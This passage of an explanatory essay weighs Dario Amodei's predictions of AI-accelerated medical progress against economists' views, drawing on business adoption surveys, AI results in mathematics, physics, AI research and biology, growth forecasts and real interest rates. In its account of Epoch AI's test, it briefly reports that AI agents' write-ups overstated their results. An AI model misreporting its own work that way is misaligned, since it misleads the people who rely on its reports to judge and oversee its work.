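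This is why Goldschlag and Ozimek look for barriers that arise after invention. They point to evidence that ideas now spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest, that a slower-growing workforce has led to fewer start-ups, and that large firms use political connections to protect themselves. If they are right, AI could give the leading firms thousands of new ideas without changing most of the economy much.

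The evidence for this is indirect, though. The common part of growth is whatever patents and other measured factors don't explain, so it includes the effects of the 2008 financial crisis as well as those of any barrier to the spread of ideas. It could also include the effects of ideas that firms don't patent, which might be getting harder to find. The results also don't prove that research causes the patents or that patents cause the growth.

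Fort and colleagues' findings are also closer to Bloom and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research gives firms more patents each year without necessarily making their stock of patents grow faster. A firm with 100 patents that adds ten increases its stock by 10%, but once it has 200, it must add 20 to match that rate. American research spending tripled over the period they studied, but the growth they estimate came from ideas did not rise steadily.

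Their figures also suggest that firms get less than proportional returns from research. In the mid-2010s, patents rose roughly in proportion to research spending raised to the power of 0.48. If that relationship held for larger increases, a firm that spent ten times as much on research would get about three times as many patents (10^0.48). This is well short of Amodei's factor of ten, though it is only a rough indication because no firm in the data tried anything like powerful AI.

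AI might also weaken the barrier. Fort and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude as an idea that many firms can use at once to become more productive. If laggards fall behind because they can't access the leaders' knowledge, a cheap AI that anyone can rent should help them more than another patent would.

### Research or ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett objected to the developers' emphasis on science. They expect AI to bring very fast growth, perhaps ten times today's rate or more, but mostly by doing ordinary work. They made this case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

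They start from the sources of growth in American output per hour between 1988 and 2022:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Private research | 0.2 |
| Public research | 0.2 |
| More capital per worker | About 0.95 |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | About 0.55 |
| Total | 1.9 |

Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth. If AI made research contribute ten times as much and nothing else changed, growth would rise from 1.9% to 5.5% a year. Erdil and Barnett accept that such a gain is possible. But they calculate that output responds about five times as strongly to labour in general as to research, and American employers spend 20 times as much on other labour as on researchers. An AI that could do both research and other work would be worth more in ordinary jobs than in research.

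The accounting probably understates research's contribution to growth. Firms buy more machines partly because research has made the machines better, so some of the growth credited to capital is due to research. In the standard growth model, with labour's weight in production at the 0.6 that Erdil and Barnett use, counting that growth raises research's share from about 20% to 35%, which is still less than half. The figures also leave out the value of better health itself.

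Their argument about timing is more relevant to Amodei. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications, and judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. They argue that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will already be doing a large share of everyone else's work, so science will speed up late.

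Amodei's powerful AI is meant to do more than reason. In February 2026 he told Patel that the best scores on a test of computer use had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. With that kind of progress, AI could take over some of the tasks on Erdil and Barnett's list well before robots can handle tissue samples. But if Erdil and Barnett are broadly right, progress in medicine will depend on how fast ordinary businesses adopt AI, because those businesses build the equipment and infrastructure that experiments need.

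### Amodei's two exponentials

In the same interview, Amodei described two fast exponential trends, one in what AI models can do and another, lagging behind it, in how widely the economy uses them. He expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

Amodei's evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. It grew by another few billion in January 2026. He conceded that growth of tenfold a year can't last, and guessed it would slow somewhat during 2026.

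He also explained why large companies take longer. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is easy to set up, and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. There, lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to give everyone access. The executives have to decide it is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels below them, and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei said many companies are still taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process despite these hurdles.

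Patel doubted that such delays matter much. He argued that firms would adopt AI quickly if it could do the job, because they already hire people all the time, even though new employees need months to learn what an AI could read in minutes and are harder to vet than another copy of a model that already works. On this view, slow adoption mostly shows that the models are not good enough yet.

Amodei agreed that powerful AI had not arrived, and thought that even when it did, it would take time to spread. He guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow within one or two years, or five at most. His prediction and Cowen's of 30 years are about different things. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so AI companies could earn $2 trillion while most schools and hospitals carried on much as before.

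### What businesses did with AI in 2026

Revenue measures what firms buy, not how much they use it or whether they produce more. The 2026 data differ greatly depending on which of these is measured.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used it to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that use by this broader measure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

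How does that compare with electricity? New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate *k*:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *c* × *e*^(*kt*),

where *p* is the share that has adopted, *t* is time in years and *c* sets the starting point. For electric motors between 1909 and 1929, *k* was about 0.12. For AI in American businesses between November 2025 and October 2026, it was about 0.50. If AI kept up that pace, it would go from 25% to 78% in just under five years, where electric motors took 20.

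This supports Amodei's claim that AI is spreading faster, but it overstates the difference. The electricity figures measure the share of factory power that motors supplied, while the Census counts a whole business as a user if it used AI at all during a two-week period. Large firms are more likely to count because one department's use is enough. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the results by size up to October, when 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. These figures therefore can't be used to test Amodei's claim that start-ups move first.

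Firms that use AI do not necessarily use it much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The Census figure is far lower, probably in part because the Census includes many tiny businesses. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

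Changes in output are rarer still. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. Their answers cover years in which AI was much weaker, and an executive may not notice a small improvement, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.

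The Census results on jobs look similar. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. These answers are not very precise. Two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of businesses used AI, so some of those reports were probably mistaken.

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold during 2025, while the share of American businesses using AI grew by about 40% over the following 11 months. A developer's revenue can grow much faster than adoption because existing customers spend more or switch from competitors. There was a similar gap early in the history of electricity, when the horsepower of electric motors in American factories grew almost tenfold between 1899 and 1909 but manufacturing productivity growth hardly sped up. Heavy buying would have little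 effect on output early in a slow transformation, but also if firms were buying something that would never help them much.

In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. So one of the main sectors Cowen considers slow has not been slow to try AI. But he also predicted that such sectors would use it badly, which these figures don't measure.

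### How far electricity is a guide to AI

History is most useful for showing where the gains come from. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved a little coal, while those who rebuilt the factory gained much more. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is probably like the textile mill that used one motor for 1,200 looms.

The record is a much weaker guide to how long the change will take. Economists have only a few technologies of this importance to study, and each spread under different conditions. Electrification had to wait for factories to wear out and for power companies to build lines, whereas AI reaches customers through computers and networks they already own. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI also estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative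 technology.

If AI shortened the entire delay by a factor of about four, as the Census figures suggest, the 36 years between the first factory motor and the productivity surge would become eight or nine. The surge would then begin around 2031, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But companies may not be able to reorganise four times as fast, even if they can sign up for AI that quickly.

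AI also differs from the electric motor in that it could help with the reorganisation. It can rewrite old software, draft a training plan or check a contract. Amodei made a similar point about old software, but added that somebody still has to tell the model to rewrite it. The approvals he described are harder to hand over to AI, because a company's lawyers and managers are responsible for the outcome. If firms came to trust AI with those decisions too, electrification would be a poor guide to what followed.

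Amodei's medical predictions depend less on how quickly the average firm adopts AI than on how quickly laboratories, trial hospitals and regulators do. Drug companies compete with one another, much as factories did in the 1920s, so they have good reason to reorganise their laboratories around AI. Public hospitals and the FDA face much less pressure from competitors, and most of the ten years between a drug's first human trial and its approval depends on them.

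## Results from AI used in research, 2025 to 2026

Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years starts when powerful AI arrives, so results from weaker systems cannot settle whether he is right. They do indicate where research speeds up first. By late 2026 the most striking gains were in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and whose answers a computer can check.

### Mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that carry $1 million each. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of the seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The problem concerns the equations that engineers use to describe moving air, water and blood:

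∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force, with the density set to 1. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·*u* = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth has to stay smooth.

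OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, moving faster as it shrinks. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The official problem allows a disproof to use such a force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

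OpenAI's researchers started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They told some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and other groups to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them that result, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

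If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person works in about 440 years. Amodei expects this kind of parallel effort from millions of copies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the problems attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

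The 88 hours may leave out some human work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had made significant progress on the problem in August and that rumours of their method reached OpenAI. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. If a human idea set the direction, the time people spent finding it should be added to the 88 hours.

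The next release used much less computing per result. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the proofs come with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that the others may contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

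Dividing 90 years by 88 hours does not give a meaningful speed-up, because mathematicians did not work on Navier–Stokes continuously and the agents could read the mathematicians' work. But anyone who doubted that AI could do original research at this level was wrong. Cowen had not doubted this, since he had already exempted specialised calculations from his O-ring argument.

Even in mathematics, people still have to read and understand the proofs, which is slow. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal argued that understanding is the real goal and that solving problems is only a proxy for it (Terence Tao and colleagues, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the main results. The speed-up in mathematics is enormous if a proof only has to be true, but smaller if somebody also has to understand it.

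### Theoretical physics

Calculations in theoretical physics don't need laboratories. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from experts in areas ranging from fluids to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 of the 50 correctly at an average cost of $2.33.

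At first the agent seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the physicists looked again, they found that the errors were in their own solutions and that the agent's answers were correct.

However, these exercises only required applying known methods. In one, the agent had to take a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and redo it in four. The experts held back important open problems for their own papers, so the test could not measure whether AI can solve those. In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models had to work out what follows when the conditions of a theory change. Without tools, they solved between 19% and 74% of these problems, and they still made conceptual errors with tools.

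Chandra and colleagues write that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and suggest why. A physicist has to build a theory, find a good question to ask of it, and then turn that question into a calculation. Agents excel at the last step. In the physicists' experience, agents choose dull problems and, when they get stuck, are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting one. This explanation doesn't come from economics, but it describes a bottleneck. If calculation takes up a third of a project and becomes instant, the project goes only one and a half times as fast.

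Amodei would probably see this as temporary, since choosing good problems is also a form of intelligence. He concedes that accelerator data is scarce, and that shortage would be harder to overcome.

### AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and biology because it requires experiments, but they run on computers. It is also the field where someone has tried to measure directly how much AI shortens the time research takes.

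METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

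METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause it. But its estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's own figures understate its earlier progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, so real research ability may have grown faster or slower.

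Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, used a simple economic model to ask how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) assumes that an AI system's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

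Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one. The rate of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for new methods getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

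People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Growth economists dispute Cotra's choice of σ. The table repeats the calculation with σ at 0.5, so experiments limit labour more. It keeps the other assumptions, attributes the whole acceleration to AI, and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new methods.

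| METR's estimate of progress | Speed-up needed in finding methods | Labour speed-up if σ = 1 | Labour speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers' models included) | 1.8 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's models only) | 2.8 | 8 | Impossible |

With σ at 0.5 and labour accounting for half of research, even infinite labour could only double the rate of discovery. So if 1.9 is right, either AI research has weaker bottlenecks than economists' usual figures imply, or AI has also made the experiments more efficient. If 1.4 is closer, there could still be a strong bottleneck.

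Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An economist would want to see the evidence for that, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

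OpenAI says its agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI put the figure at 23% in March. Success depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

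Researchers choose what to delegate, so 46% of delegated tasks is probably a much smaller share of all research. Even if agents did 46% of all the work instantly, the rest would still take 54% of the original time, so research would go 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't grow as fast as measures such as the number of experiments.

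Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. It asked them to invent a way to train AI models that would match a recent human method they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results.

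This was one invention, which its human authors had already shown to be possible, so the test gives little evidence of how often agents might find something else. The result is compatible with METR's estimate, because agents can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. METR likewise reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

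### From code to products

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added about eight times as much code a day as they had before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that AI has therefore plausibly more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. One reason for doubt, raised in a comment on Kwa's post, is that programmers may now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

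The economist Mert Demirer and co-authors Musolff and Yang measured how much gets lost along the way for software in general. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

| | Activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
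| Anthropic | Code per day: 8 times | Model progress: 1.9 times |
| Software developers | Coding activity: up to 2.8 times | Software releases: 1.3 times |

The two rows cover different periods and kinds of output, but in both, most of the gain on the task does not appear in the final result. The figures for developers are what one would expect if coding had taken about 36% of the time needed for a release and the rest of the work, such as testing and deciding what to build, had not sped up. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

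A less discouraging explanation is that developers may be using AI to improve existing programs or write small tools for themselves, which never appear as releases. Much of the extra code might also be for unfinished products. The downloads suggest that people's limited time and attention for new software is a constraint AI can't easily remove.

Epoch AI found a smaller gap when it tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they use for people. The best model scored 65%, which is impressive, but someone usually still has to correct work at that level.

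### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. If the system proves useful, it would be the sort of discovery Amodei wants to see ten times as often.

As of early October, however, nobody knew what the system does. Agents can find an unusual group of genes by comparing sequences, but to learn its function, biologists normally have to make the proteins, put them into cells and see what happens. AI might make the wait much shorter than CRISPR's 25 years by suggesting what to test first, and a few weeks without an answer are no evidence that it can't.

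The discovery may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (October 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them (The New York Times, September 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21 hours understate the work behind the discovery, as the 88 hours may for Navier–Stokes.

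A single fast search can't establish that biology as a whole has sped up, so economists prefer to measure what laboratories produce. The best-known attempt to do this was discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student in economics, reported that an AI tool had led scientists at a large company to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and develop 17% more product prototypes. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the results, so the figures, which still circulate, are not reliable evidence.

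*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably caused only part of the difference. The range of topics studied also shrank by about 5%, apparently because AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data. Amodei wants AI to open up new areas, so biologists who doubt him because AI depends on existing data could cite this finding.

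The number of AI-discovered drugs in human trials rose from 17 in 2020 to 67 in 2023, according to *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024). But companies were testing several thousand drugs at the time, so the AI-discovered ones were only about 1% of the total. Some of those might have entered trials even without AI.

Counts of drugs in development are not yet much use for judging the AI models of 2026. Even rentosertib, now in Phase III trials, came from AI systems of 2019 to 2021. A company that chose a target in September 2026 and moved as fast as rentosertib's developer would need two to two and a half years to give the drug to its first volunteer. The lack of a surge in new drugs is therefore poor evidence against Amodei's claim, but it also means that he can't yet cite medicine as evidence for it.

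### Slow experiments or weaker AI?

Mathematics sped up dramatically and AI research perhaps doubled in speed, but medicine has not yet sped up measurably. The bottleneck argument implies roughly this order, because slow steps are easiest to avoid in mathematics and hardest to avoid in medicine. But the order would be the same if AI were simply better at mathematics. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems that a computer marks automatically, which they can't do with theories of ageing.

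If the gap exists because today's AI is not good enough at biology, better models will close much of it, but they will soon be held up too if the cause is the time that cells and patients take to respond.

The results support both explanations. In Epoch AI's test, the agents could run their experiments on computers and had a generous budget, so they mainly lacked a good enough idea. In physics, too, agents calculate superbly but choose poor questions. Amodei has reason to expect these shortages of ability to shrink. The enzyme case is different, because the search took less than a day and left a question that a database probably can't answer.

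Economists deserve only limited credit for the pattern, because it is easy to find a bottleneck afterwards in any field that failed to speed up. Their argument counts as a prediction only if someone names the slow step in advance. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett came close to doing so in 2025, when they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks. If all 14 tasks took equal time and AI did those six instantly, the scientist would work 1.75 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 13 of the tasks, and several of them, such as preparing tissue samples, are physical work.

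## Forecasts, surveys and market prices

Most economists who have estimated AI's effects have forecast GDP or productivity, not medical progress. Their figures are only an indirect test of Amodei's claim, but they indicate how large a gain economists would expect from faster research.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

In February 2025 Cowen estimated that AI would raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, which he called "very much a guess". He gave the same figure in May 2026, telling an audience in New York that growth would be 2.5% instead of 2%, not the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley expect (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

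Cowen's reasons count more strongly against 20% growth than in favour of 2.5%. Suppose the slow sectors make up 45% of the economy, the middle of his latest estimate, and keep growing at 2% while the rest speeds up to 10%. The whole economy would then grow by 6.4%. For it to grow by only 2.5%, the faster part could grow by only 2.9%.

Cowen also points out that growth in North America has rarely been far from 2%, whatever people invented, and admits he can't fully explain why. He argues that anyone else who can't explain it should not be confident in a forecast far from 2%. That is a fair warning, but the steady 2% dates only from the industrial age. Before about 1800, income per person grew much more slowly almost everywhere, so growth has sped up sharply at least once.

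Half a point sounds small, but it compounds. The table shows the size of the economy as a multiple of today's.

| Annual growth | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 2.21 |
| 2.5% | 1.28 | 2.69 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 1,470 |

After ten years, the extra half point of growth makes the economy 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, which most people would hardly notice. After 40 years it is 22% larger, and the extra output equals almost half of today's economy. Cowen can therefore call the change small from year to year and still expect a very different world in a few decades. But even with AI, the economy would still have taken 40 years to achieve 50 years of growth, whereas Amodei hopes for 50 years of medical progress in five.

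They may disagree less about medicine than these numbers suggest. Cowen also expects people to live much longer eventually.

### Other forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, the OECD, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the economist Anton Korinek. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) adds one from the labour economist Gad Levanon. The table compares these estimates with Cowen's guess, the Jones and Tonetti simulations and Amodei's prediction.

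| Who | When | Prediction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Total factor productivity growth up 0.07 points a year | 10 years | Only near-term uses of AI |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Total factor productivity growth up 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | 10 years | Depends on adoption |
| OECD | 2025 | Labour productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 10 years | Countries highly exposed to AI |
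| Penn Wharton | 2025 | GDP 1.5% higher, then 3.7% higher | By 2035, then 2075 | None |
| Cowen | 2025 and 2026 | GDP growth up 0.5 points a year | No end date | None |
| Levanon | 2026 | GDP growth of 3 to 4% a year | To 2031 | No recession |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2026 | GDP growth of 2.5%, or over 6% | By 2075, or by 2030 | Depends on how fast machines improve |
| Korinek | 2024 | Productivity growth above 18% a year | No date | AI that outperforms most workers |
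| Amodei | 2024 | 50 to 100 years of medical progress | 5 to 10 years | Powerful AI has arrived |

Korinek's figure is more than 250 times Acemoglu's, but both could be right because Acemoglu assumed modest AI and Korinek assumed AI that can replace most workers. Levanon's forecast will be easier to check because 2031 is close and the only condition is no recession.

Some economists have staked money on their views. One bet is on whether inflation-adjusted American GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance. That is surprisingly high for growth the United States has not experienced since the Second World War, but a single bet is weak evidence of what economists in general believe.

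Large American banks expect economic growth of between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, down from 2.6% in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026). They attribute the slowdown mainly to slower growth in AI investment. So part of the growth that AI has brought so far comes from building data centres rather than from using them.

### Economists and AI experts in the same survey

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, about 3% of whom completed a survey that took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. It also included 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

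The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the 69 participants "leading economists", but only two of them came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. The participants were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting for these differences changed the results little.

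Everyone received three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the "slow" one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" one, it handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the "rapid" one, AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or even days. Karger and colleagues stressed that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that firms might be slow to use it.

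On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
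| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario is close to Amodei's prediction for research and goes further on robots. Even so, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%, and the median AI expert 5.3%. To explain why good technology might bring little growth, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

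The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. Some AI experts expected growth far above 10%.

Karger and colleagues asked about growth, jobs, wealth and policy, but not about diseases, new drugs or life expectancy. Faster research appeared only as an assumption in the scenarios. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists expect much faster research to produce limited growth, but it doesn't show how many diseases they think that research would cure.

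### Do they disagree about AI or about its effects?

People can disagree about growth because they expect powerful AI at different times, or because they expect different things to happen once it exists. A forecaster who thinks in scenarios combines the two:

expected growth = *p* × growth if AI progress is rapid + (1 − *p*) × growth otherwise,

where *p* is the chance of rapid progress.

The median economist's forecasts roughly fit this formula with *p* at 14%, growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario and about 2.3% otherwise. If the events of 2026 persuaded this economist to raise *p* to 50%, expected growth in the late 2040s would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. If the economist instead kept *p* at 14% but came to believe that rapid progress would bring growth of 20%, expected growth would rise by 2.3 percentage points.

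Karger and colleagues found that the experts in their survey disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they differed over what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differed over how soon it would arrive. Cunningham (2025) had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether the AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within each group of experts than between groups, so economists and AI experts are not two opposing camps.

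Faster AI progress alone will therefore not persuade most economists that the developers are right. However, some respondents may have struggled to take the rapid scenario seriously, because it is easier to accept the premise that robots can work in any factory than to work out what 20 years of that would do to output. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about economics is doubt about the AI in the scenario.

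### What interest rates imply

Cowen also cites financial markets as evidence. He wrote in 2025 that investors know about AI, and yet "current prices are not forecasting any kind of very rapid transformation". The most relevant price is the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation.

Somebody who expects to be six times richer in ten years has little reason to save today and a good reason to borrow. If millions of people feel that way, there are too few lenders for all the borrowers, and interest rates rise. The standard formula is

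*r* = *ρ* + *θg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, and *g* is the yearly growth they expect in their consumption. *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often put it between 1 and 2. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and 20% gives 21%.

On 2 December 2026, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.91% a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). So investors as a whole did not expect 20% growth throughout the coming decade.

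The yield had risen, though, from just over 2% when Cowen made the argument. If higher expected growth caused the entire rise of about 0.8 percentage points, investors had raised their forecasts of annual growth by 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on *θ*, a range that includes Cowen's half a point.

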